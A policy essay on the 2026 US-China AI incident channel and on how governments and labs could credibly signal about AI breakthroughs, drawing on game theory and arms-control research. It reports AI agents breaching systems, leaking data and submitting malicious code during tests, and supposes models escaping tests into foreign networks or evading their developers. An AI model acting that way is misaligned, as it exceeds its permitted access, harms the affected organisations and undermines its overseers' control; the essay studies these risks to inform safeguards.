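Governments can be slow to learn of such accidents. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and that nobody told the Australian government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident completely unacceptable. Australia is a close American ally, and Beijing would probably react much worse to a three-month silence.

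Incidents can also involve Chinese models. In an interview reported in Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. He believed this had helped convince Chinese officials of AI's power.

### From New York to Shenzhen

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, American officials at first sought a narrower protocol to keep the most powerful models away from criminals and other non-state groups, according to Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026). Two months later, Quartz reported, China wanted the talks to be technical rather than political and had still not decided which ministries would attend. In early September, Xiao, a Tsinghua University scholar, called it remarkable in *Beijing and Washington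 Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that the two countries had held no official AI dialogue for more than two years while incidents multiplied.

On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent told reporters he wanted the two leading AI powers to be less opaque to each other, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Chinese state media said only that the two sides had discussed issues relating to AI. The two sides kept American chip export controls out of the talks, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Lawrence and Nitzberg's *Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence 'hotline' agreement* (2026) reported that the final decision on the American side was Trump's.

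The White House made the announcement late on Friday 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Hours earlier, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, analysts at the Institute for Security and Technology, had written in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. That is arguably still true, because each government published its own text and the two presidents do not appear to have signed a common one.

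China released its version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two texts, which are nearly identical. The American text uses "SI" where the Chinese one uses "AI", although the White House said both sides had agreed on the new term. The White House also wrote that the two countries had "established" a dialogue on the technology, but according to both texts, they had only agreed to establish the incident channel.

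A week later, on 3 October, Bessent told Axios that he planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would accept it. It is unclear why he would need to propose one if the presidents had already agreed to it. Most likely, they had agreed to have a channel and left their officials to negotiate what it would cover.

Bessent added a little in his New York speech on 10 November, saying that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the Chinese account of the same speech, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), he said that the two countries were still setting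 up the dialogue. The Moscow hotline took ten weeks to open after the signing, so a six-week delay is not alarming, but in 1963 the two governments had already settled on the equipment and the route.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence but did not define it. Under the September texts, the dialogue's next exchange was due in November, and IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took this to be the presidents' own meeting. It is unclear whether the Shenzhen meeting was that exchange or officials held a separate session. The presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade,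 tech disputes linger* (2026).

### What remains open

The September texts establish that there will be a bilateral channel for incidents. Bessent's remarks give some idea of the American view on what the texts leave open, but they do not bind China.

| Question | September texts | Bessent's remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Which events must a government report? | "AI incidents" or "SI incidents", with no definition | Threats to national security; talks also covered uncontrolled agents and cyber or biological misuse by non-state groups |
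| Who reports? | No provision | No office named |
| How fast? | No provision | No deadline |
| In how much detail? | No provision | No list of contents |
| What must the receiver do? | No provision | No duty mentioned |

Berkowitz pointed out these gaps within hours of the announcement. The first matters most because the definition of an incident determines how busy the channel will be. Fortune reported that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI alone had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. If every such case required a notice, the channel would carry a steady flow of minor reports, as the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers do, and the staff at both ends would get practice. But an urgent notice might sit in a queue with trivial ones.

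Bessent's standard of a threat to national security would prevent overuse of the line, but the two governments would often disagree about what meets it. An American official might consider a brief intrusion into a Chinese shipping company too minor to report, while Chinese investigators who found it might suspect that the United States was preparing a blockade. A better test may be whether the other side could mistake the event for a deliberate act. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents similarly covered activities that the other side might misread.

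It is also uncertain who would send a notice. The Treasury led the American side of the negotiation, but it does not run AI tests or defend networks. In 2024 the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation to the Geneva AI talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* lists four Chinese bodies that supported those talks, including the science ministry and the internet regulator. If a notice had to pass through all four, China's first reply could easily take days.

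It is not always clear who should report an accident. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing an American model, Claude Mythos 5, when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute said no harm resulted. If the project had belonged to a Chinese company, the first government to know the facts would have been Britain's, which is not part of the channel.

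A government can also report only the accidents it knows about, and the companies that run the tests learn of them first. A deadline of a few hours for reports between Washington and Beijing would therefore be of little use unless American labs had a shorter deadline for telling Washington. Bessent told Axios that the government's reviews of new models were voluntary, although the administration reserved the right to step in.

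### One intrusion, two interpretations

A text from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University warns that governments could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for intentional escalation. A hypothetical case shows how that might happen and how a notice could help.

Suppose an American lab is testing an unreleased model's hacking ability. A configuration mistake lets the model reach the open internet, and it enters the network of a company that runs a Chinese port. Six hours later, the company's security staff find the intruder and trace it to servers in the United States. The American and Chinese navies are both exercising near Taiwan that week. Chinese officials have to decide whether the intrusion is an accident or the start of an attack on their ports.

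Now suppose the lab notices its mistake at two o'clock, stops the test and calls a designated office in Washington. By four o'clock Beijing has a written notice listing the time of the intrusion, the network affected, the addresses the traffic came from and what the lab does not yet know. The notice also states that the lab has shut the model down and that an update will follow at noon. The port company can check part of this against its own records, since the traffic from those addresses should have stopped at two.

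Much of a notice's credibility comes from its timing. Suppose that Chinese officials who knew only about the intrusion would think an attack four times as likely as an accident, which is a probability of 80%. In 90% of real accidents, Washington would send a notice before China complained. A government carrying out an attack would do so in perhaps 5% of cases, because the defenders would learn from the notice where to look, which would ruin the operation. The early notice therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by 5/90, lowering them from 4:1 to about 2:9, a probability of 18%.

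An explanation that arrives after China has complained is much less convincing, because a government caught attacking would also be tempted to call it an accident. If 60% of attackers would do that, and honest governments would still explain themselves 90% of the time, the probability that the incident was an attack falls only to 73%.

These figures are invented, but they also illustrate a drawback. Once China expects notices, the absence of one becomes evidence of an attack. With the same numbers, the probability of an attack rises from 80% to about 97% if no early notice comes. If a lab were slow to discover its own accident, its government would look guilty, and the channel would have made matters worse. A strict duty to notify therefore requires labs that can detect an escape quickly. Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosures suggest that American labs can't yet do this reliably.

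A hostile government might also report one intrusion to distract attention from another, so Chinese investigators would presumably still search the rest of the port's network. The notice would help them only if the receiving office passed it on. That office therefore needs duties too, which could include acknowledging the message within an hour, telling the affected company, sending back what its own investigators find, and delaying any retaliation until an agreed time. The sender also takes a risk, because a notice reveals a weak spot in a foreign network to everyone who handles it.

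### Earlier designs

Christian Ruhl made the case for an AI hotline in *Lawfare* in June 2024, more than two years before Bessent's proposal. He argued that governments should try to prevent AI disasters but also need a way to respond when prevention fails. In his first example, an American autonomous vehicle loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants to tell China that whatever the vehicle is doing is unintended. In his second, China learns that an advanced AI system built by a civilian lab in a third country has started accumulating resources on stock markets and trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure, and the two governments may have only minutes to act together.

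For the lost vehicle, a written message to a duty officer would be enough, and the existing defence links could carry it if someone answered. The runaway system requires a conversation between people who can order networks shut down. It also involves a warning about somebody else's AI, which a duty to report one's own accidents would not cover. The September texts are vague enough to include both cases.

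*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, makes a more detailed proposal that is closer to what the governments announced. They want a standing body to agree on definitions, share information routinely, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists would sit in subgroups, while the existing military talks would handle accidents involving physical machines. Their model is the maritime consultation of 1998, and they argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit.

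The maritime talks are an imperfect model, since China cancelled them in 2022. But the order of the tasks makes sense, because officials who have never agreed on what an incident is will have trouble reporting one quickly. Reviewing incidents afterwards would also let the two sides correct the definition, much as the American and Soviet navies used their yearly meetings to argue over particular encounters. Kelly and colleagues likewise argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis.

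### The sceptics' case

Trump agreed to the channel but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He has also argued that slowing AI development would help China catch up. Neither view conflicts with the channel, since reporting an accident does not slow anyone's research. But the channel depends on American companies telling their government about accidents quickly, and an administration that dislikes rules for AI may never require them to.

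Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, set another limit when he wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Opponents could describe a shared definition of incidents, or a joint review of an American lab's mistake, as such drift.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the last official channel for AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, did not survive the change of American administration. China might also abandon the new one. Geopolitechs thinks Beijing saw the Geneva talks partly as a way to stabilise the wider relationship, as climate talks had been. A government that treats a channel as a benefit of good relations may withdraw it when relations worsen, which is when accidents are most dangerous. The two governments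 have many possible causes for a quarrel. Washington, for example, tightened its limits on AI chip exports just before the Shenzhen meeting.

Supporters can answer that the channel costs little and that both countries are exposed to the same accidents. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in Dominican Republic Post's *What's the US–China AI 'hotline' that Trump plans to pitch to Xi* (2026), called it "an obvious win for both sides". The idea does seem good for both, but the unanswered calls of 2001, 2009 and 2023 are a reason to wait for evidence that the channel works. A prompt reply to a notice about a minor intrusion would be better evidence than another summit announcement.

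### Incidents and breakthroughs

Both governments may want to contain an AI incident. If an AI agent got loose in a Chinese port's network, China would want it removed, and the United States would want to avoid suspicion of having sent it. But a government that makes an AI breakthrough may want to hide it. Less than two weeks before he proposed the channel, Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to Gonzalez's *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (2026). An official who believes that would want to hear of a Chinese breakthrough immediately but would have strong reason to keep an American one secret.

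Neither September text mentions breakthroughs, and neither does Bessent's list of uncontrolled agents and non-state misuse. The dialogue is supposed to cover the "risks and benefits" of AI, so officials could raise breakthroughs there, but they would not have to disclose anything. A lab that automated its own research without an incident would have nothing to report, and its government could stay silent without breaking any promise.

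In practice the two categories overlap. A notice that an unreleased model has broken into a well-defended network also reveals that the model can do this. Governments therefore have a motive to hide accidents involving their strongest systems, which are the accidents their rivals most need to know about. Limiting notices to effects, such as which network the model entered and what it changed there, would only partly solve this problem, because a skilled investigator can learn much about an intruder from the damage.

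The overlap is greatest if a breakthrough goes wrong. A lab might find that a model able to improve itself had also begun to evade its developers. The lab's government would need foreign help to contain the model, but asking would reveal the lead it hoped to keep. The government might well wait a few days, hoping that the lab could fix the problem alone.

In the hypothetical case of states A and B, A could use such a channel to ask about the newspaper's report that a lab in B has automated AI research. B's duty officer could truthfully reply that no incident had occurred. The reply would be the same whether the report was true or false, so it should not change A's estimate of B's capabilities. An honest incident notice might even raise that estimate. If B reported that an unreleased model had escaped from a test into A's power grid, A could be reassured about B's intentions and still conclude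 that the model was as strong as the newspaper said.

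## What could a government say about a breakthrough that its rival would believe?

Suppose state B can reach state A within minutes, and tells it that a newspaper report about B's lab is wrong. If B would have sent much the same message had the report been right, A has learned very little from it.

A plain denial is cheap talk, a message that takes no sacrifice to send and the recipient cannot check. A costly signal is an action or disclosure that a deceiver would find too expensive or too hard to copy. Economists have studied both in settings such as hiring and bargaining, and political scientists have applied the ideas to wars and arms races, but only part of this research applies to AI.

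### Why rivals do not simply tell each other

War is so destructive that two rational governments should usually be able to find a settlement both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that they can fail because they often can't convincingly tell each other how strong they are or how willing they are to fight. Each gains from misleading the other, since a state that seems stronger than it is may win concessions, and one that hides its strength may keep the advantage of surprise. Without this incentive to mislead, governments could correct their misjudgments of each other by sharing what they know, so Fearon finds misjudgment, a common explanation for war, incomplete on its own.

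In Fearon's model, a defender announces which interests it would fight for, and a challenger then decides how much to seize. If the defender loses nothing by making the announcement, it will say whatever leads the challenger to seize the least, regardless of how willing it is to fight. The challenger knows this and ignores the announcement, so the risk of war doesn't change.

On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but Germany's foreign secretary had already discounted it, writing on 18 July that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

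A signal is informative if its costs would deter a bluffing state from sending it. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops and making a public commitment that would lose a leader support at home if it proved false. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguishes between sinking costs, which a state incurs immediately, and tying hands, where it arranges to incur costs later if it breaks its word. Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two more kinds and finds in experiments that one of them, reducible costs, can improve credibility even when the costs are low.

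Many of these signals show that a state will fight. State B instead wants to convince A that it is not a threat, and mobilising troops would do little to help.

### How a state can prove good intentions

*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) argues that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. A trustworthy state does this by making a gesture that an untrustworthy one would find too risky.

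In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested a version of Kydd's theory on 321 people, mostly students, who played in pairs for two rounds. Each player was either benign or hostile, and nobody knew their partner's type. In the second round, a benign player received $1 if both cooperated, 67 cents for exploiting a cooperative partner, 33 cents if neither cooperated and nothing for cooperating alone. A hostile player received $1 for exploiting a cooperative partner and 67 cents if both cooperated, with the other amounts unchanged. The first round used the same amounts multiplied by a factor between 0.2 and 2.

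With these payoffs, a player's opening move can reveal its type. Suppose a third of players are benign, and only they open by cooperating. A cooperative opening wins a benign partner's trust, which is worth about 22 cents on average in the second round to either type. If the factor is 1, this opening costs a benign player about 11 cents on average and a hostile player about 33 cents, because the hostile player also gives up the chance to exploit someone. A benign player should therefore open by cooperating if the factor is below 2, and a hostile player only if it is below two-thirds. Between those values, only benign players should cooperate at the start, so a cooperative opening identifies a benign player.

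The participants followed this logic only loosely. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative openings when the factor was 0.2 and nearly 85% when it was 2, so a cooperative opening was more informative at higher stakes. But when only a third of players were benign, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate in the second round 60–80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Low initial trust was thus a serious obstacle in the laboratory, whereas in Kydd's theory it only means that the first step has to be smaller.

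In AI, a press release would be too easy to issue to be convincing, and a complete shutdown would be too dangerous. B might instead delay one large training run for a month and let A's observers confirm the delay. A racing state would be very reluctant to lose the month, while an honest one could survive the loss even if A turned out to be racing. But Kydd's process takes at least two rounds, and A has only three days.

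### Aumann's objection

Promises of restraint have a particular weakness, which the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, reprints his example. With labels changed to fit AI, one state's payoffs are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 9 | 0 |
| **Race** | 8 | 7 |

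Both states do best if both hold back. But holding back while the rival races is disastrous, so a state should do it only if it is more than 87.5% sure that its rival will too. The rival might try to provide that confidence by promising to hold back.

A state that intends to race also wants its rival to hold back, because its payoff is then 8, instead of 7 if both race. It will therefore promise restraint just as an honest state would. Aumann concluded that an agreement to hold back "conveys no information" about what either side will do.

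### When talk can prevent an arms race

In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) find that talk can prevent an arms race under some conditions, even though every state wants its rival to hold back whether or not it plans to arm itself.

In the model, two states decide simultaneously whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, both get 0. A state that builds pays a cost *c*, which its rival does not know. If only one state builds, it also gains an advantage *µ*, and its rival loses *d*. Because *d* is larger than any state's cost, every state would rather build than be the only one without the weapon.

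A state whose cost is below *µ* will build whatever its rival does. Even if such states are very rare, they can start an arms race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *d* is 100, *µ* is 0.9 and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 90. Then 1% of states would build regardless. A 1% risk of losing 100 is enough to make any state with a cost below about 1.9 build too, and 2.1% of states have costs that low. With the risk now at 2.1%, 3.3% of states build, and then 4.6%. After about two dozen steps of this reasoning, every state builds, although all of them would have been better off if nobody had. In general, if *F*(*c*) is the share of states with costs of *c* or less, every state ends up building whenever *F*(*c*) × *d* is at least *c* at every level of cost.

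If each state could call itself a dove or a hawk before deciding, not all would answer truthfully, because aggressive states would do better by posing as doves. Baliga and Sjöström find a less obvious arrangement that no state would gain by departing from.

- States with the highest costs, which are the great majority, say "dove". They hold back if the rival also says "dove".
- States with the lowest costs also say "dove", but they build anyway.
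- States in between say "hawk". They mainly want to match whatever the rival does, and this message tells them what to expect. Two hawks both hold back, while a hawk and a dove both build.

Liars can still say "dove", but the word is informative because the in-between states do not use it. In the spiral, fear spread from the few aggressive states to the majority through these in-between states. Once a state knows that its rival is not an in-between state, the remaining risk is small enough to accept. As *µ* approaches zero, the probability of an arms race falls from one to almost zero. However, an aggressive state will occasionally arm against a state in the majority that trusted it. Baliga and Sjöström's example of a false dove is Hitler, who in 1935 agreed to limit the German fleet to 35% of Britain's without intending to respect the limit.

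The result assumes that few states would build regardless, that the gain from building alone is small, that a state can't infer its rival's costs from its own, and that striking first brings no large advantage. Both states must also expect the messages to mean something, because there is always another equilibrium in which all messages are ignored.

AI fits some of these assumptions badly. The first assumption may hold, since Rendall and colleagues find that China does not so far appear determined to race to superintelligence. But a government that expects the winner of an AI race to dominate the world sees a very large gain from racing while its rival holds back, and talk does not help when racing is always the better choice. The two countries' costs may also fall together, for instance if a published discovery makes self-improving AI easier for both.

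Baliga and Sjöström also state that cheap talk cannot solve a problem caused by a faulty warning system. A false newspaper report is much like a faulty warning. Talk works in their model because each state is unsure what the other wants. By this reasoning, B may do more good by saying it will hold back if A does than by disputing what its lab has achieved.

*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) also presents a model in which statements about intentions change beliefs. A threatened state in the model has options besides fighting or backing down, such as arming or finding new allies, so hostile words may bring a response the speaker would rather avoid.

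### What people do with each other's promises

*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) tested Aumann's objection with 160 participants in Manchester, who played ten rounds against different opponents. In one game, as in Aumann's, players who chose the safe option earned more if their opponent cooperated, so they had a reason to promise cooperation falsely. In the other, the safe option paid the same whatever the opponent did, which removed the reason to lie.

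| | Reason to lie | No reason to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated, without messages | 5.5% | 2% |
| Both cooperated, with messages | 18.5% | 70% |
| Promises to cooperate that players kept | 45% | 87% |
| Only one cooperated, without messages | 27% | 30% |
| Only one cooperated, with messages | 47% | 13.5% |

The evidence supported Aumann's objection fairly well. Talk helped a little even where players had a reason to lie, but it also left one player cooperating alone much more often. In an arms race, that player would be the state that trusted its rival and fell behind.

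Charness found much more cooperation in Barcelona, using the same kind of game but with only one player in each pair sending a message, on paper. Both players cooperated 86% of the time when senders wrote the message before choosing what to do, 38% when they wrote it after choosing, and 16% when nobody sent messages. Charness also tried the Manchester payoffs and got 84%, so the payoffs do not explain the difference between the two studies. It may come from the one-way messages, the paper forms or the different participants.

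A control experiment used a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player earns more by cheating whatever the other player does. Senders promised 79% of the time that they would cooperate, but kept about one promise in ten. Both players cooperated in only 2% of cases.

A government that denies a breakthrough is like the senders who had already chosen, because whether its lab has automated AI research is already settled. A promise of future restraint is closer to the more successful version of the game, as long as the temptation to cheat is modest. Even then, governments would probably be more suspicious than students playing for about $10, because they have more to lose and employ people to plan for the worst.

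### What a denial is worth

When B sends a message, A should use Bayes' rule to update its odds that B has the breakthrough. A multiplies its prior odds by the chance that B would send the message if it had the breakthrough, divided by the chance that B would send it if it did not.

The numbers here are illustrative. A puts the chance that B has the breakthrough at 30%, and will leave the agreement and race if its estimate stays above 20%. That threshold means A considers being left behind four times as bad as losing the agreement. An innocent B would deny the report 95% of the time, and a guilty B 80% of the time. After a denial, A's estimate should be:

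(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.240 / 0.905 ≈ 27%

A would still race. Silence from B would make A more suspicious, since a guilty B is four times as likely to stay silent as an innocent one. Suppose B can offer evidence that an innocent state would show 95% of the time and a guilty one could fake 10% of the time.

| What B does | Chance if innocent | Chance if guilty | A's new estimate |
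|---|---|---|---|
| Denies the report | 95% | 80% | 27% |
| Stays silent | 5% | 20% | 63% |
| Shows evidence | 95% | 10% | 4% |
| Shows no evidence | 5% | 90% | 89% |

Imperfect evidence would be enough to keep A in the agreement, even if a guilty state could fake it 55% of the time. With the stricter 9% threshold from the original hypothetical case, the limit is about 22%. Repeating a denial makes it almost no more credible, because a government that has decided to lie will tell the same lie through its ambassador, its hotline and its president.

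Silence is informative only if an innocent government would normally answer. China has often been slow to respond to American calls. If an innocent B stayed silent 40% of the time and a guilty B 50%, silence would raise A's estimate of the chance that B is guilty only from 30% to 35%. A habit of replying slowly therefore makes a real warning sign harder to recognise.

### Five messages

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) offers a useful test of whether to believe a message, which is whether the speaker would want the listener to believe it only if it were true. An employer can believe what a job applicant says about her ability if she would be miserable in a job beyond it. But if the harder job also pays more and she would want it regardless, the employer learns nothing from her claim.

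Most of what B might say about a breakthrough fails this test, so B's credibility depends mainly on what A can check. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Message | How believable | What A can check |
|---|---|---|
| "We will answer questions by tomorrow" | High, but it reveals nothing about the breakthrough | Whether the answers arrive |
| "That was an accident" | Fairly high if early and detailed | Its own network records |
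| "We are pausing" | Low to moderate | Some activity at known data centres |
| "The report is false" | Low | Little, unless the denial is specific |
| "We have it but will not use it" | High for the admission, very low for the promise | Almost nothing |

**"We will answer questions by tomorrow."** A will soon know whether B has kept this promise, and a missed deadline is easier to interpret than ordinary silence. But a guilty government could make the same promise to gain a day, and waiting uses up one of A's three days. The promise is therefore worth most if B also names the official who will reply and the questions they may answer.

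**"That was an accident."** As in the case of the Chinese port, A can check part of this message against its own records, and the message is most convincing when it comes early. It does not help with a breakthrough that has caused no incident.

**"We are pausing."** Aumann's objection applies here, because a state that is secretly racing would want its rival to believe this. A can look for signs such as lower electricity use at a known data centre or cancelled chip orders. But a data centre that has stopped training a new model may still be busy serving customers, and a lab can move its work elsewhere. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines the more general problem states face in limiting a technology's military uses without giving up its valuable civilian ones.

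Markets could make the announcement more credible. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* argues that well-meaning leaders can sometimes reveal their intentions just by announcing them, if businesses then make expensive adjustments because they expect cooperation. If B publicly announced a pause, chip suppliers might cut production and investors might move their money, which would make restarting expensive. A private message over a hotline would not have this effect.

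**"The report is false."** B cannot easily prove that none of its labs has made the breakthrough. It can make the denial more specific, for example by stating that the lab in the report ran no training job above a certain size in the past three months. A could check this against its own intelligence. A specific lie is also riskier, because a single leaked document can expose it. That risk does not always deter a government from lying, as Brezhnev's 1979 reply about Afghanistan showed.

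If B said **"We have it but will not use it,"** A would probably believe the admission, because making it could provoke the reaction B fears. Still, B might be exaggerating its strength to win concessions. The promise is much less credible, because B could use the model to speed up its own AI research entirely inside the lab, where A could not see it.

Sincerity would not solve this problem, because B's leaders may mean what they say today and still change their minds once the model is strong enough. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but either of whom would shoot the other in the back if he could do so safely. Each knows exactly what the other wants, so neither can trust a truce. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's explanations to states racing for superintelligence and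 treats this commitment problem as the more serious. This message might be the most dangerous of the five to send, and in some models even true information can make a race worse.

### The price of proof

B could show A some evidence, but doing so is risky. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty. Fearon argues that a better-informed Russia might have compromised. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its army, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have ruined the plan.

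Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors who visit a base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons also learn how to attack it. An agreement needs enough monitoring to make cheating too risky, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the agreement. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

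In Coe and Vaynman's model, what prevents arms control agreements is that inspections expose other military secrets too. If monitoring revealed nothing else of military value, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Distrust alone therefore can't explain why arms control is rare, since good inspections could replace trust.

Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Iraq feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq's refusals then looked like evidence of hidden weapons and contributed to the American invasion in 2003. By contrast, the great powers managed to limit large warships between the world wars because spies could count ships under construction without inspectors.

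Coe and Vaynman did not study AI, but their reasoning suggests that the trade-off would be severe. They expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships because cyber weapons are not large objects that look different from civilian ones, and neither are AI models. To show that its best model is weak, B might let A's experts test it. The experts would learn what the model can do, how far B has fallen behind and perhaps how to get around the model's safeguards. If B instead opened its training records, A might learn ways to improve its own models. Access to B's computers would help A plan to steal the model or sabotage the data centre.

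Even this might not be enough, because B could show a weak model and hide a strong one. A would need to know that the lab's computers had not been used for anything else, and checking that would involve inspecting commercial and military work unrelated to the newspaper's story.

An innocent state may therefore refuse to provide proof, and may even benefit from its rival's uncertainty. In Baliga and Sjostrom's *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, a small state that keeps inspectors out has less reason to build weapons because its rival's uncertainty partly substitutes for them, though that uncertainty does not always protect it from attack.

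The Bayes example shows how A could misread such a refusal. The table above assumed that an innocent B would almost always show its evidence, so a refusal raised A's estimate to 89%. If only half of innocent states would take the risk of showing it, the same refusal should raise the estimate to about 44%. A would still race under the 20% rule, but 44% might not justify a more drastic step, such as attacking the data centre.

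B can reduce the trade-off by choosing evidence that exposes few other secrets. Electricity records from the lab named in the story would reveal little about the design of its models. They could support a claim that the lab had not run a huge training job, but they would be almost no help in judging whether AI had taken over its research, which might need no unusual amount of power. A supervised test of the lab's best model would be more relevant but would expose more secrets. B's engineers would need time to work out what the test would give away, and A's to decide what result would convince them. Neither side is likely to finish in the three days after the story appears.

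## Could AI labs reassure one another directly?

Engineers from two rival states would struggle to agree on a convincing test within three days of a newspaper story. Competing labs could work out much of such a test in advance, and some already share information.

### What a chief scientist can settle

A lab's chief scientist knows how the newest model did on internal tests, how much computing power each project gets and which decisions the lab still leaves to people. The government usually learns these things only if the lab tells it. A president who wants to answer a rival's question has to ask an official, who asks the lab, and some detail is lost as the answer is passed back.

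A chief scientist would also know to ask whether people or AI pick the experiments, which distinguishes full automation from the halfway stage in which AI only writes most of the code. If two chief scientists meant different things by "automated", they could clear up the misunderstanding in an afternoon, while presidents might exchange several messages before noticing it.

Some of the people who would make such a call have already taken the same public position. According to Fortune (2026), the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July petition for tools to slow AI development. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

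### Why would a competitor believe the answer?

A lab that is ahead may deny its lead so that competitors do not speed up, but it may also want to sound strong to investors. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in September 2026, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market.

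Reputation gives some protection against lying. Chief scientists expect to deal with each other again, and researchers who move between companies could expose a false denial. But a lab that thought it had gained a permanent lead would care much less about its reputation with competitors, just when they most needed the truth.

Outside evaluators offer something better than a personal assurance. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier lab give a team of them continuous access, much like that of employees. The evaluators would check that the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains its models and the finished products. They would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic immediately committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,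 said his company would do the same. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November.

These evaluators could ease the trade-off between transparency and security that makes arms inspections so hard. An evaluator who had worked inside a lab for months could tell a competitor that people still chose the lab's experiments, without handing over any code. This would be an extra job for the evaluators, and the lab would have to authorise it before a crisis.

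In a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objects to Amodei's comparison of private evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors are effective because the government can punish the bank, and private evaluators have no such power behind them. The objection is weaker when evaluators only have to report what they find, since a competitor checking a rumour needs an honest report more than a penalty. But a lab could still hide a project from its evaluators, or end their access when they became inconvenient.

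### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit, supported by AI companies, that works on safety and security. Its director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI was not among them.

In March 2025 the member companies signed an information-sharing agreement. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information:

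- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards)
- threats, such as attempts to break into a model or manipulate it
- "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm

Of the information covered by the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement, "capabilities of concern" comes closest to a reported breakthrough. The Forum's *Progress Update* gives examples that include help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and "model autonomy", which would arguably cover a model that could run AI research by itself. The update says members have shared information under the agreement, and mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. A company can share all of these without showing how close it is to automating its research.

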